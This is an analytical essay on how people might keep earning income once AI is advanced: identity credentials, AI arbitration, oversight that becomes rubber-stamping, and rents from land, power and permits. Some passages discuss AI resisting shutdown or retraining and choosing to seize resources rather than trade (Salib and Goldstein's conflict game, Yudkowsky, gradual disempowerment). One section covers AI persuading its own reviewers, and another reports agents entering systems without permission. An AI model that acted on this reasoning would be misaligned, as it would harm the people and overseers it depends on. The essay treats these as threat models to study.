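The best-known system is World, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. A device called an Orb photographs a person's irises, and software turns the pattern into a code and checks that the person has not enrolled before. The person's phone holds a secret key. When a website asks for proof, the phone uses the key to show that its owner is one of the enrolled people, without revealing which one. It also produces a number that is the same each time for that website but different for every other, so the website can detect a second registration, but two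 websites can't compare numbers to track the person.

A person can let an agent use their credential, and World released tools for this in 2026. A ticket seller could then limit each person to two tickets, however many agents they run. This creates little paid work, because most people who run agents can use their own credential for free. People would pay for someone else's mainly to get round a limit.

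In 2023, news reports described buyers in China paying $30 or less for World credentials from people in countries such as Cambodia and Kenya. If an extra account is worth $5 a month to the buyer, the buyer won't pay more than $5 a month to rent a credential, and competition from millions of poorer people would probably push the price much lower. World can make resale harder by asking for a fresh scan of the owner's face. The buyer would then have to pay the owner to be available for each scan, which might cost more than the account is worth.

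A credential doesn't show whether its owner understood or approved what the agent did, so it can't replace an engineer's signature or a patient's consent. Catalini and colleagues also expect proof of human involvement to become a luxury, but that demand would come from customers.

### Settling disputes between AI agents

If a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent disagree about a late delivery, they need a judge that neither the buyer nor the supplier controls. A person could be useful even if an AI system understood the contract better, because the losing side has to accept the decision or a court has to enforce it. Both are less likely if the judge runs on a model that the other side developed.

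An AI judge is also easier to rehearse against. If both sides know which model will decide the case, each can try thousands of arguments on its own copy and submit the one that wins most often. They can't do this with a human judge, though simulations of individual people may eventually come close. The parties could reduce the problem by choosing the model at random after both have submitted their arguments, or by using several models from different companies.

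Human judges will be too expensive for most small disputes. If a case takes three hours at $400 an hour, the arbitrator costs more than a $1,000 delivery is worth. The agents could instead put the payment in escrow and agree in advance to use a tracking record to decide who gets it. People are more likely to keep judging cases where the stakes are high or the contract doesn't cover what happened.

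The law also protects some of these cases. Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026) explains that SB 574 forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. It also reports that a Quebec court annulled an arbitration award because the arbitrator had improperly delegated to AI. In 2025, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that depend only on documents. The AI drafts the decision, but a human arbitrator reviews it before it becomes final. Reviewing takes less of the arbitrator's time, so arbitrators would earn less per case, and less in total unless the lower price attracted many more disputes.

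### Approval as a routine

People who approve many similar decisions often stop examining them. In 2010 an employee of the American mortgage company GMAC testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, or roughly one a minute, without checking that they were correct. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that over two months doctors at the health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by a computer system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report, saying the system was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures.

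In a 2022 review of 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms, the legal scholar Ben Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide that oversight. He warned that such policies can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable because a person is nominally in charge.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that the approval is meaningless, because a careful reviewer will approve about 99% of an AI system's decisions if the system is right 99% of the time. Employers can check whether reviewers are paying attention by inserting known errors, much as airport security agencies add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans to test screeners. But employers have to pay for the tests and the slower reviews, when a quick signature might satisfy the law.

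### AI that persuades its approvers

An AI system could also talk a careful reviewer into agreeing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with either an AI model or a person arguing for the policy.

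The researchers gave the human side several advantages. They ran a tournament with 1,154 entrants to find the most persuasive members of the public. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies and were paid to research them for about eight hours. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the AI that had beaten them. The table shows how far each group changed people's views, compared with a chat about something unrelated.

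| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group. In the last experiment, AI also raised more than three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers did.

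The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to similar speeds and lengths, it did no better than the coached debaters.

Hackenburg and colleagues mention the risk that AI systems with the wrong aims could influence the people who audit them, but they did not test it. Their participants were members of the public discussing politics, with no professional duty to find mistakes and nothing to lose by changing their minds. An engineer who has to sign a bridge design may be harder to persuade. But knowing more about the issue helped only a little in the study. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

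A company that wants a meaningful decision could limit the AI to a short written case and have the reviewer get the facts elsewhere. This would remove the advantage that seems to have mattered most in the experiments. It would also take longer, so each approval would cost more, and the reviewer might miss something important that a longer explanation would have included.

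## Land, power and permits that people control

A farmer who leases a field beside a substation to a data centre operator is paid for access to the land, not for work. Someone hired to sign off on an AI system's decisions must stay attentive to be worth hiring, but the farmer can ignore the field all year and still collect the rent. The rent would continue even if a young child inherited the field.

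People could still charge for access if a model outperformed them at every job, because its chips would need a building, electricity and a permit. The rent depends on how many other sites would suit a data centre equally well, and on who can block their use.

### What AI systems need and who controls it

| Need | Who controls it | How concentrated control is |
|---|---|---|
| Sites | Farmers, companies, households and governments | Low for land in general (the United States has nearly two million farms), high for land next to spare grid capacity |
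| Electricity | Power companies, grid operators and regulators | Many generators, but usually one local grid |
| Water | Cities, farmers and governments; in Texas, landowners generally own the groundwater under their land | High locally, because moving water is expensive |
| Chips and chip factories | Shareholders of a few companies | Very high: TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print them |
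| Private data | The companies and public bodies that collected it | High for any one dataset, such as a hospital's records |
| Permission to build | Local, state and national governments | One or two governments for any given site |

Most people own little of what is scarcest. Anyone with a pension may hold a small stake in a chip company, but the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. These figures come from *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025), an essay by an economist and a podcaster.

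Private data often belongs to someone other than the people it came from. In 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year to train AI on its users' posts. The users had no say in the price, and an equal split among Reddit's roughly 73 million daily users would have given each of them less than a dollar a year.

### How much electricity data centres use

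Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before but still only an estimated 1.5% of world demand, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA). Use by AI-focused data centres grew by 50%, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In its November outlook, the agency projected that data centres would use about 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Its earlier projection was 950 terawatt-hours, about 3% of world demand and more than Japan uses today.

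Local power shortages are much worse than the world total suggests. The United States, China and the European Union have about 80% of data-centre capacity, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, planned data centres would need far more power than the grids can supply. TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* notes that new power lines can take three to five times as long to build as wind or solar farms. A site that already has spare grid capacity can therefore save a developer years.

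The IEA studied share prices since ChatGPT's launch and found that AI had not raised those of energy companies in general, because it accounts for too little of their sales. But the value of companies that make gas turbines and electrical equipment has become more closely tied to AI. Investors seem to expect the money to go to whoever sells the parts in shortest supply. These currently include memory for AI chips, which the IEA expects to stay scarce until at least the end of 2027.

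### What sets the rent

A buyer will pay no more for an asset than it would cost to do without it. Suppose a company wants to build a data centre on a field beside a substation. Its next best site is 30 miles away and would need a new power line and water pipe, costing $10 million a year. Either site would earn $100,000 a year as farmland, and the distant owner would accept that amount. The company will therefore pay up to $10.1 million a year for the field, because above that price the distant site is cheaper.

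The owner may not get that much. If no other company wants the field, any rent above $100,000 leaves the owner better off than farming, and the two sides have to bargain over the $10 million. A rival company with the same need would push the rent towards the maximum.

Suppose the neighbour's field, which is just as close to the substation, also comes up for lease. The company needs only one field. If one owner asks for $10 million, the other can ask for $9 million, and they can keep undercutting each other until the rent is barely above $100,000. Either field would still save the company $10 million a year, but the company would now keep the saving.

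If a second company also needs a field, both owners can charge about $10 million again. More AI raises rents only when demand for good sites grows faster than supply. When a grid operator builds a new substation, it creates more good sites, so the owners near the old one lose income even though their land is as useful as before.

A government has a stronger position than either owner because it can refuse both fields and the distant site, leaving the company to look outside the government's territory. If building in another state would cost $40 million a year more, the government could demand up to that much a year in taxes and other payments, however many fields its farmers offered. A national government could demand even more. Governments can also refuse for reasons unrelated to money, such as voters' dislike of the noise, and then no offer may be enough.

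Governments often give up the advantage of controlling permits by competing with one another. Texas's tax breaks for data centres have grown to more than $1 billion a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*, so the state was in effect paying data centres to build there.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre waiting to join the grid run by ERCOT, the state's main grid operator. None could connect until the audit was complete. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that each project had to disclose its finances, owners, power and water use, and plans to limit noise and traffic. ERCOT postponed Batch Zero, its first group study of large new power users. It also stopped allowing data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to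 switch on, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

The order probably did not cover about 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or projects that would generate all their own power on site, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Gas generators need air permits, so Abbott narrowed the gap for on-site power on 21 September when he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centres. Some permits were still approved. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that the agency suspended them and shut down its automated filing system after environmental groups noticed.

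Only the environmental pause has clearly ended. The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, and its first permit after the restart appears to have gone to SpaceX for a $24 billion project (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze*). As of 28 November, there was no public sign that ERCOT had lifted the pause on connections. ERCOT is due to report to the state's utility regulator by 10 December, and the regulator plans to discuss the findings a week later. Abbott lost re-election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January and has promised to keep data-centre approvals on hold until legislators pass stricter laws.

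When the pause began, a field beside a substation immediately lost most of its advantage because its owner could no longer offer a buyer a connection. Many landowners would have been disappointed even without the pause, because the queue held more than 1,800 projects totaling 474 gigawatts, in a state where demand has never gone much above 90. In September ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects with 66 gigawatts in its top tier and excluded 373 projects with 302 gigawatts from Batch Zero. A landowner who has promised a field to one of the excluded projects may wait years and still not sell it.

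The order also gave officials wide discretion. National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* notes that it listed what information to collect but set no standard for passing, so two similar projects could get opposite answers. That uncertainty hurts developers and makes a state with clear rules more attractive, even if its taxes are higher.

So far Texas has mostly used its authority to recover costs rather than to collect rent. Under a standard contract that the regulator's staff proposed in November, a data centre would pay for its own connection and contribute to the cost of the transmission equipment it needs. This would protect other customers from those costs but would not give them any income.

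### Limits on the land and energy that data centres use

Noah Smith, who argued that scarce compute could protect human jobs, would like governments to put more permanent limits on data centres. In his 2026 note to *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he calls for laws to stop AI from taking too much of the energy and land that people need, though perhaps not the hard cap that Senator Bernie Sanders wants. He gives no figure, and he doubts whether limits will be necessary, since chips may stay scarce without them.

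A limit could help people by leaving more land and power for homes and farms, which would keep them affordable. It might also keep compute scarce, so that companies have a reason to keep hiring people.

The second benefit is much less certain than the first. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. If that continued for two years, data centres could do 100 times as many of the same tasks with the same electricity. A limit would still restrict some AI work, because new uses such as video generation can need hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text answer. But it would not fix the amount of AI labour. Even if it did, wages might not rise, because in Restrepo's model the amount of compute stops affecting them once AI does part of every job.

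Companies can also build data centres elsewhere. New York imposed a year-long halt in July, a month before Texas's order, but a worldwide limit would need an agreement among governments that would each gain by breaking it.

A limit might also block projects that do no harm. TechRadar reports that the IEA found no consistent link between data centres and higher electricity prices. Where a grid has spare capacity, a new customer can lower everyone's bills by sharing the fixed costs. Prices are more likely to rise where the grid needs new lines and power stations, but a government could charge the data centre for these instead of rejecting it.

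Any limit also creates a valuable right to operate, and somebody will own it. Suppose Texas capped data centres at 20 gigawatts, and each gigawatt earned $500 million a year after all costs. The right to run them would be worth $10 billion a year. If the state gave existing data centres their permits free, their owners would keep that money. If it auctioned the permits every year, it could pay each Texan a little over $300 a year.

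### How owners could lose the income

Instead of renting a grid connection, an AI company could install gas generators, although the IEA calculates that a reliable supply would take 30–70% more generating capacity than the data centre uses. For a 100-megawatt data centre, at an assumed $2 million per megawatt, the spare generators alone would cost $60–140 million. Avoiding the expense of generators makes a grid connection valuable, but the cost of on-site power also limits what a company would pay for one, and cheaper generators or batteries would lower that limit. For now turbines are scarce, and the IEA expects only 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030, compared with about 120 gigawatts of new data-centre capacity.

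A company can easily change sites before construction, but moving is hard once the building and power lines are in place. A landlord could then demand far more when the lease ends, so a careful company buys the land or signs a very long lease. The chips inside wear out or become outdated much sooner than the building does. Trammell and Patel cite research that AI chips lose about 30% of their value each year, so the owner soon has to decide where to put the next ones.

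Faster growth makes it easier for investors to leave a country that raises taxes. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its taxes. The investor leaves existing capital where it is and puts all new investment in the other country. The low-tax country then has twice as much of the capital after around a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at 100%.

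Owners may also sell their land. At 5% interest, a field that earns $10 million a year is worth $200 million, and an AI-run firm could offer that much and collect the rent from then on. The farmer's family would stay rich if they invested the money, but if they spent it, their grandchildren would have no rent and nothing else to sell. A government can't sell its power to refuse as easily, although it can limit that power by signing a long contract.

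People who keep their land can still fall behind. If rent grows by 5% a year while the economy grows by 20%, after 20 years the rent is 2.7 times as high, but its share of all income has fallen by 93%. The owner can buy more than before, yet would struggle to outbid people who had reinvested in chips and robots. This would not happen if land became the main limit on growth. In a lecture on the economics of AI, Korinek recalls that land once was, which made the lords who controlled it the most powerful people in the economy. He expects the bottleneck to be the most valuable thing again, but does not know whether it will be energy, certain minerals or something else.

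Natural resources are far from that position today. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources receive about 5% of world income, with few signs of a rise. They think this share could eventually approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories fill the available land, but that it may stay low for a long time before then.

### Who owns the machines

Trammell and Patel think the main source of income under full automation will be machines, which investors can keep adding to. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because a worker with two hands gains little from a third hammer. As the rich bought more hammers, each hammer earned less and the workers who could use them earned more.

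Robots that need no workers would break that pattern. Another robot would stay useful however many there were, and the share of income going to owners of capital would rise towards 100%. Income would then be about as unequal as wealth is now. Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63.

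Trammell and Patel expect inequality to keep rising from there, because those who save more pull further ahead each year and the rich can buy into young private companies that small investors can't reach. Private firms hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

Owning a home would not give people much to sell to AI systems. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, but an ordinary house contributes nothing to making chips, robots or energy. Most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people, so the land itself may be worth little to AI systems. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

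A proposed remedy is a steep tax on large fortunes. Countries would have to agree on it, because capital can leave any country that imposes the tax on its own.

The economist Brian Albrecht, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), accepts that capital's share of income may rise a lot, perhaps to 70% or 80%, but thinks predictions of nearly 100% go too far. He argues that the share could approach 100% only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or capital grew forever. Capital would keep growing only if returns never fell below what investors require. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want a 3% return on top, each new machine must earn at least 33% of its price a year, however many already exist. A shortage of land could push returns below that.

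His objection is strong against the claim that this will happen soon, but weaker once AI can do every job, because machines are then close to the perfect substitutes he describes. If land stopped the growth of capital, much of the income would go to landowners, so workers would not necessarily gain.

Albrecht also argues that a tax on capital would hurt workers. If savers insist on a certain return after tax, they invest less until returns rise to cover the tax. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. An agreement between countries would stop capital from moving abroad but could not make people save. The loss of pay matters most while people still earn wages. When wages are a tiny part of income, most people have more to gain from the tax revenue than they could lose in pay.

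In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi agrees that inequality would grow without limit under Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but he doubts those assumptions. Trammell and Patel take for granted that people still own the capital, that governments can still collect taxes, and that whoever has the most power respects property. If AI systems could own property, Zvi expects the best AI investors to end up with nearly all of it. He also questions whether inequality is the right worry. In an economy that rich, a very small tax could keep everyone in comfort, and he would not mind if someone else owned a galaxy. He worries more that great wealth turns into political power.

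### People who own little

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% hold no shares. Higher rents and profits don't benefit them directly, and they may pay more for housing. In Abilene, Texas, where a large data-centre campus is nearly complete, Kern reports that housing rents are up by nearly 50%, which benefits landlords at tenants' expense.

Tenants can benefit from the tax revenue the city collects. Representatives of Oracle, which is taking over the campus, say Abilene will collect about $30 million a year from it even after a tax reduction, or about $230 for each of the city's roughly 130,000 residents. Oracle's representatives also promise 1,000 long-term jobs, although the Texas Tribune put the number of people needed to run the campus at about 100. For people who don't own land there, the tax revenue may be more dependable than the jobs.

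A tax on land has an advantage over other taxes, because nobody can avoid it by moving the land abroad or making less of it. Suppose the government took $8 million of the $10 million that the farmer by the substation earns from the field's location. The farmer would still lease the field, since the remaining $2.1 million is far more than farming it would earn.

A tax on rent can raise no more than the rent itself. If natural resources earn 5% of world income, taxing all of that income away would raise nearly $6 trillion a year at today's incomes, or about $700 per person. Taxing urban land would add to that. Trammell and Patel, Albrecht, and Zvi all see merit in taxing land, but all except Albrecht point out that it would not stop the largest fortunes from growing. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, prefer to deal with the consequences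 with a tax-funded basic income.

Public ownership gives people an income that doesn't depend on a new tax. Alaska invests part of its oil revenue and pays every eligible resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Norway has used its oil money to buy about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. This protects Norwegians against the problem of fixed owners, because they now own a growing part of the world's companies as well as the oil left under the sea. A government that charged data centres for land, power or permits could invest the money in the same way, giving people who own nothing a share in AI's profits.

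Trammell and Patel also consider a state that owns all the capital. It would not have to plan the economy, because AI-run businesses could still compete and respond to prices while citizens received the profits. But everyone's income would depend on one owner, and on citizens keeping control of the state after it no longer needed their work or taxes.

None of this helps a country with little to tax or own. Poor countries have caught up with rich ones by bringing machines to underused workers, and Trammell and Patel expect this to stop working once machines can run without workers. Oil and gas have brought data centres to the Gulf states. But even if the poorest countries owned all the world's natural resources, they would receive only about 5% of world income, and foreigners already own much of the resources in their territory, including about half of South Africa's. The rest of their income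 would have to come from richer countries, a hope that Trammell and Patel call even more utopian than a global tax on capital.

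## Whether AI systems would keep paying rather than take

A farmer can charge rent for a field only if the company that wants it can't move in without paying. Wages, fees and rents all depend on each side being able to refuse the deal and be left alone. The theory of comparative advantage shows that both sides can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but it doesn't address whether one side could do better still by taking what it wants.

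Courts and police make it a bad idea for most buyers today to take things without paying. If an AI system became stronger than the courts, or a few people did by controlling AI, they could choose whether to pay.

### When a stronger party prefers to trade

Suppose a stronger party wants a power station that belongs to a weaker one. Owning the station would be worth V to the stronger party, but force would destroy a share d of that value and cost c. If it buys the electricity instead, it gains g a year, which is worth g / r today at an interest rate of r. Taking pays better than trading if

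V × (1 − d) − c > g / r

In the first row of this table, the station is worth 100, taking it by force costs 30 and destroys a fifth of its value, trade earns the stronger party 6 a year, and the interest rate is 10%. Each later row changes only the values listed in it.

| Situation | Value of taking | Value of trading | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 60 | Trade |
| Force costs 10 | 70 | 60 | Take |
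| Force destroys nothing | 70 | 60 | Take |
| Force costs 10 but destroys half | 40 | 60 | Trade |
| Trade gains only 3 a year | 50 | 30 | Take |
| Trade ends after ten years | 50 | 37 | Take |

If the weaker party can wreck half the station before losing it, the stronger party will go on paying, even when it could win the fight with little effort.

The weaker party can also avoid conflict by charging less. When force costs 10, the stronger party still prefers trade if it gains a little over 7 a year from trading instead of 6. People might therefore keep selling to AI systems for a long time, but at prices lowered by the threat of force.

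If trade will end after ten years, the stronger party does even better by trading until then and then taking the station, a plan worth 56 today. Peaceful trade while people are useful is therefore weak evidence that they will be safe afterwards.

### Why people don't trade with ants

People who doubt that a powerful AI would trade with humanity often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks they overlook the useful work ants could do, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops or looking for leaks inside walls. Nobody can get these services by force, because killing the ants yields only some dirt and a few crumbs.

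She estimates what one such service would cost. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which is about $3 worth of sugar, and $5 a day might persuade them to give up foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip a 1.5-kilogram animal in roughly three weeks, which is about 70 grams a day. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll, so the colony could clean the floor for $5 a day. Human cleaners in the United States cost around $35 an hour.

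According to Grace, people don't trade with ants because they can't tell the ants what they want or promise them anything in return. The ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise. Some deals would need very little communication, such as a plate of honey in the garden if the ants leave the house. AI systems and people can already talk to each other, so this barrier wouldn't stop them from trading.

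Her estimate leaves out how a million ants would affect the cafeteria's business. Language may not be enough either, since an ant sent to find a leak would have to understand what a leak is. A far more capable AI might have the same trouble explaining some of its work to people.

People can look after a useful animal without bargaining with it, as they do with honeybees. American beekeepers rent hives to almond growers for roughly $200 each and give the bees shelter and care, but the beekeepers decide how much of the honey the bees keep.

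Grace concedes that people may eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to people, because ants can do things that humans can't, whereas AI may one day do everything that humans can. She adds that AI may become powerful well before then, which would leave people with niche uses for a while. Even someone without useful skills could offer to get out of the way, though an AI would pay no more for that than it would cost to remove them.

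### Salib and Goldstein's conflict game

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could make trade more attractive than force. They consider AI systems that are roughly as capable as people, can plan ahead, and have different goals from their owners. The law treats such a system as property. Its owner would want to shut it down or retrain it, because a system that shares 80% of the owner's goals is more valuable than one that shares 40%. Either action would prevent the system from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. The police and the army would side with the owner. Each side could therefore gain by disabling the other first.

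| | People attack | People leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI gets 5,000, people get 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI gets 0, people get 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The numbers are illustrative, but their order matters. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for people. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each could have had 3,000 if both had held back.

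A treaty between the two sides would not help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough, because it only transfers value from people to AI. To work, the transfer must give an obedient AI more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people must keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. A transfer of 1,500 meets both conditions if a one-sided attack by people is worth 5,000, but no transfer can if the attack is worth only 3,999. People would also be tempted to take the right back later.

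"AI Rights for Human Safety" proposes giving AI systems the rights that companies already have to own property, make contracts and sue. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Both sides would gain from such trades, and each trade would be small enough for a court to enforce. In the paper's example, a trade is worth 3 to each side, so 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 to each, which is more than either could gain from an attack that ends all future trade.

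That calculation treats a gain in the distant future as equal to one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting later gains would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that holds only if the trades are frequent. At 5% interest, one trade a day forever is worth about 22,000 today, while one a year is worth only 63. Peace in the model therefore depends on a large volume of trade as well as a long future.

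The trading also has to be open-ended. If both sides know which trade will be the last, each has a reason to attack before it, and to attack earlier still because the other side has the same reason. Even if trading is open-ended, an AI that expects people to attack should attack first. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest granting the rights early, while AI systems are still weak. People would be giving something up by granting them then, which would make it a credible sign that they intended to trade.

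The evidence cited that trade discourages violence includes a review that found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. It also includes Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims, which have less religious conflict today. These comparisons are useful for AI systems that people could still seriously harm, but they are a poor guide to what a party would do if it could win while losing almost nothing.

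### What happens when people have nothing to sell

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal stops working once people have nothing to offer. Selling land and other resources would only delay that moment, because the trade ends when the AI has bought what it wants. In the long run, the proposal depends on people's work being worth something to the AI.

Salib and Goldstein expect human labor to stay valuable to AI systems for longer than most people think. People may remain better than AI at an odd assortment of tasks. Even once AI is better at everything, people could still have a comparative advantage, as Noah Smith argues. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI whose only goal is to find prime numbers. It is better than people at every task but short of chips, so it saves its chips for finding primes and hires people to maintain its servers, paying them with vaccine formulas. If it were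 short of energy instead, they write, it would have an incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people "starve in the dark".

Like Smith, they expect AI's time to become more valuable as AI improves, so that AI gains more from delegating minor tasks. But the upper limit on human pay in Restrepo's model could be tiny compared with the value of what people own.

*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example of how much more an AI could gain by taking than by trading. A person needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video. An AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and swaps it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the AI saves 10, compared with not trading. But if the AI took the person's 10,000 joules, it could make 500 videos.

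Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that the gains from trading with people wouldn't stop a superintelligence from taking Earth's sunlight. Only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light reaches Earth, and he compares sparing it to a billionaire with $170 billion giving away the same share, $77. Comparative advantage doesn't imply that people could produce more with the sunlight than a superintelligence could. He says the theory assumes that everyone's labour will continue to exist, although feeding the workers may cost more than their work is worth.

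Salib and Goldstein's best argument that AI systems would keep paying is that war destroys resources. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning. Each could expect to get 40%, so both would prefer a deal that gave them more. But if the AI had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72% and people only 8%. Both sides would still prefer any peaceful split that left people with between 8% and 28%, so avoiding war would not guarantee people a large share.

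### Trade and force in North America

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's main historical example. He writes that comparative advantage did not guarantee that Europeans would get richer by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, because the land could be worth more than their labour.

Others object that Europeans and Native Americans traded extensively. Europeans bought beaver furs and deerskins for generations, Massachusetts accepted Native American shell beads as legal money for part of the 17th century, and colonists bought large areas of land. The question is why this trade did not prevent the later seizures.

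The economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney offered an explanation in *Raid or Trade?* (1994). When settlers had to do their own fighting, they often found it better to negotiate. A standing army moved much of the cost of fighting to taxpayers, so settlers who wanted land had less reason to pay for it. In the payoff table, this is the drop in cost from 30 to 10.

The Cherokee had farms, a written constitution and a long history of trade. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. Three years later, a small group of Cherokee signed, without their government's approval, a treaty that sold the nation's eastern lands for $5 million. The nation could not refuse the sale, and in 1838 federal troops forced the Cherokee out. By a common estimate, about 4,000 of them died.

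Both sides of the dispute are partly right. Trade lasted while Native Americans could supply what Europeans wanted and were expensive to fight. It gave Native Americans little protection once settlers wanted their land more than their furs and had an army to take it.

### Losing influence without a seizure

People could also lose their income without anyone attacking them. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work. AI could remove the need for human work and then weaken the influence people have through voting and buying.

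The American federal government gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from personal income and payroll taxes, so it has a financial interest in a population that is healthy, educated and employed. It also needs officials and soldiers who are willing to carry out its orders. If AI did this work and a few AI companies paid most of the taxes, a general strike would no longer threaten the government, and it would have more reason to please the companies than the voters.

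Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in the economy and culture to reinforce this one. As wages fall, consumers have less influence over what companies produce. Companies can spend their profits on lobbying, and AI-written news and entertainment can change what voters want. This can happen without any AI system being hostile, because each step may look sensible to whoever takes it. A firm or country that insists on using people will fall behind its rivals.

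Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubts that people would let this happen if AI systems reliably did what their users wanted at little extra cost. People could ask their AI systems to watch the government, warn them of bad laws and look after their savings. He worries more about small groups using AI to seize power. His objection is strong for people who still have votes and property, but an AI adviser can't do much for someone who has lost both. A company's AI would also serve the company just as reliably.

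Another objection is that governments already spend a lot on people who don't work. Many countries give pensioners generous benefits, which their votes help protect in democracies. But governments still depend on workers, and those workers expect to retire one day too. No modern country has been in a situation where almost nobody's work is needed.

Oil states are the closest precedent, and *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) uses them as a warning. A ruler who lives on oil revenue has less need of productive citizens and often invests less in them. Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. Haber and Menaldo (2011) followed countries over as much as two centuries and found no sign that oil and minerals made governments more authoritarian. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of oil revenue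 from foreign companies. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they exist beforehand. However, Norway's government still needs Norwegian workers.

Researchers later asked whether competition between countries would make things worse. *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* describes a 2025 talk by the political scientist Morgan MacInnes, who argued that competition sometimes forces states to treat their own citizens badly. Liam Patell, of the research group GovAI, replied with a model in which two competing states can both maintain their citizens' welfare. The model includes only two states, so the result might not hold with a third. The summary concludes that nobody has proposed an especially plausible way to keep human interests protected, and that the best plan so far is basically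 to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold".

### Keeping rights enforceable

In 2026 AI agents entered computer systems without permission, which shows that they don't always respect other people's property. But the agents had no money of their own to offer, so this doesn't show that they would choose force over a fair trade. Most proposals for protecting people's property try to make taking it difficult or expensive, rather than relying on the good character of AI systems.

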